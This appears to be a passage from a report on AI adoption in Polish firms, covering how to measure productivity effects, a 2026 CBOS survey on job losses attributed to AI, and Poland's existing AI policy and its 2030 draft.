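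Comparing AI users with other firms wouldn't settle the matter either. Users are more often large and active abroad, and such firms may well have been more productive before they adopted anything. Researchers would need each firm's value added and hours worked before and after adoption, the date on which it started, and some measure of how intensively its staff use AI. They would then subtract the change in productivity at similar firms that had not adopted it:

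effect = (P₁ − P₀ for adopters) − (P₁ − P₀ for similar non-adopters)

Here P₀ is productivity before adoption and P₁ is productivity afterwards. The calculation works only if productivity in the two groups would have followed the same trend without adoption. BKL's twin firms are a promising start because the team matched them on several of the characteristics that could distort the comparison. But 25 pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the team chose them for interviews rather than tracking their accounts over time.

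Linking a survey of AI use to firms' tax and employment records would provide much more data. Batorski has relevant expertise, since ICM UW lists combining survey, administrative and behavioral data among his research interests.

In the BKL study, AI had covered the cost of its introduction at 37% of the firms that had adopted it. But a firm that spends little can break even without becoming noticeably more productive. A free chatbot has almost no cost to recover, and Brohs and colleagues note that most firms spend little on AI and expect little from it.

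### Who has lost work

Surveys of the public can pick up effects that managers don't report. In May 2026 CBOS, whose council Batorski chairs, surveyed a random sample of 1,041 adults. Badora (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to the labour market?*, reports that 2.2% said they had lost a job or had less work because of AI. In response to a separate question, 3.1% said this had happened to a family member or close friend.

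Badora converts the 2.2% into more than 669,000 people. That estimate is based on about 23 respondents, and because of sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from roughly 400,000 to 940,000. The figure also counts a freelance translator who lost a few orders the same as someone who lost a permanent job. And respondents may not know the real cause, since an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace a contractor with a chatbot without saying so.

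The losses were concentrated among younger people. Six percent of those aged 25–34 reported one, about three times the rate among everyone else. Administrative and office workers, graduates, private-sector employees and residents of large cities were also overrepresented. This pattern broadly matches the exposure estimates, which makes it more credible, but it remains tentative because it rests on only 23 cases.

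Only 7% of the adults surveyed were afraid of losing work to AI, while 91% were not. The sample represents all adults, including pensioners and others with no job to lose, so the share of workers who were afraid is probably higher.

### The draft national AI policy

Brohs and colleagues list some of the goals for business in the government's existing AI policy, which dates from 2020. By 2023, the policy was meant to increase firms' use of AI, for example through tax relief for research and innovation, and to give managers reliable information about adopting it. By 2027, it was meant to improve Polish managers' AI skills. In the BKL survey, 44% of firms said their managers followed technological trends and 42% said they had the right skills for managing change, so there is still a lot to do by 2027.

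The draft resolution of 15 April 2026, Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku”* (2026), would repeal the existing policy and establish a new one running to 2030. Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state at the digital affairs ministry, sent the draft out for comment with a 30-day deadline. A limited search found no record that the cabinet has adopted it. The cabinet adopted a separate document, Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026) ("State digitalization strategy"), on 9 June 2026.

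The draft, Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r.* ("Policy for the development of AI in Poland to 2030"), discusses skills, science, education and talent in a chapter on the Polish AI "ecosystem" that also covers infrastructure and open data. Another chapter covers AI in public administration. According to the accompanying justification, Rada Ministrów's *Uzasadnienie*, the policy will bring together the needs of administration, business, science and society and will be carried out in stages.

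Brohs and colleagues argue that support for firms at an early stage should concentrate on IT infrastructure and staff skills, while more advanced firms need help with suitable business processes, funding for innovation and digitalization across the whole firm. There would be enough demand for public money, since 53% of firms using AI or planning to use it wanted external funding for it within 12 months.

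Batorski has no recommendations for business on record to compare with either plan. His chapter's advice to public institutions begins with experiments on everyday tasks, which need far less infrastructure than the BKL proposal. Such experiments are probably the better starting point for a small firm trying out a free chatbot, provided it keeps confidential data out of them. A firm that wants AI to work from its own records would need to put those records in order first.
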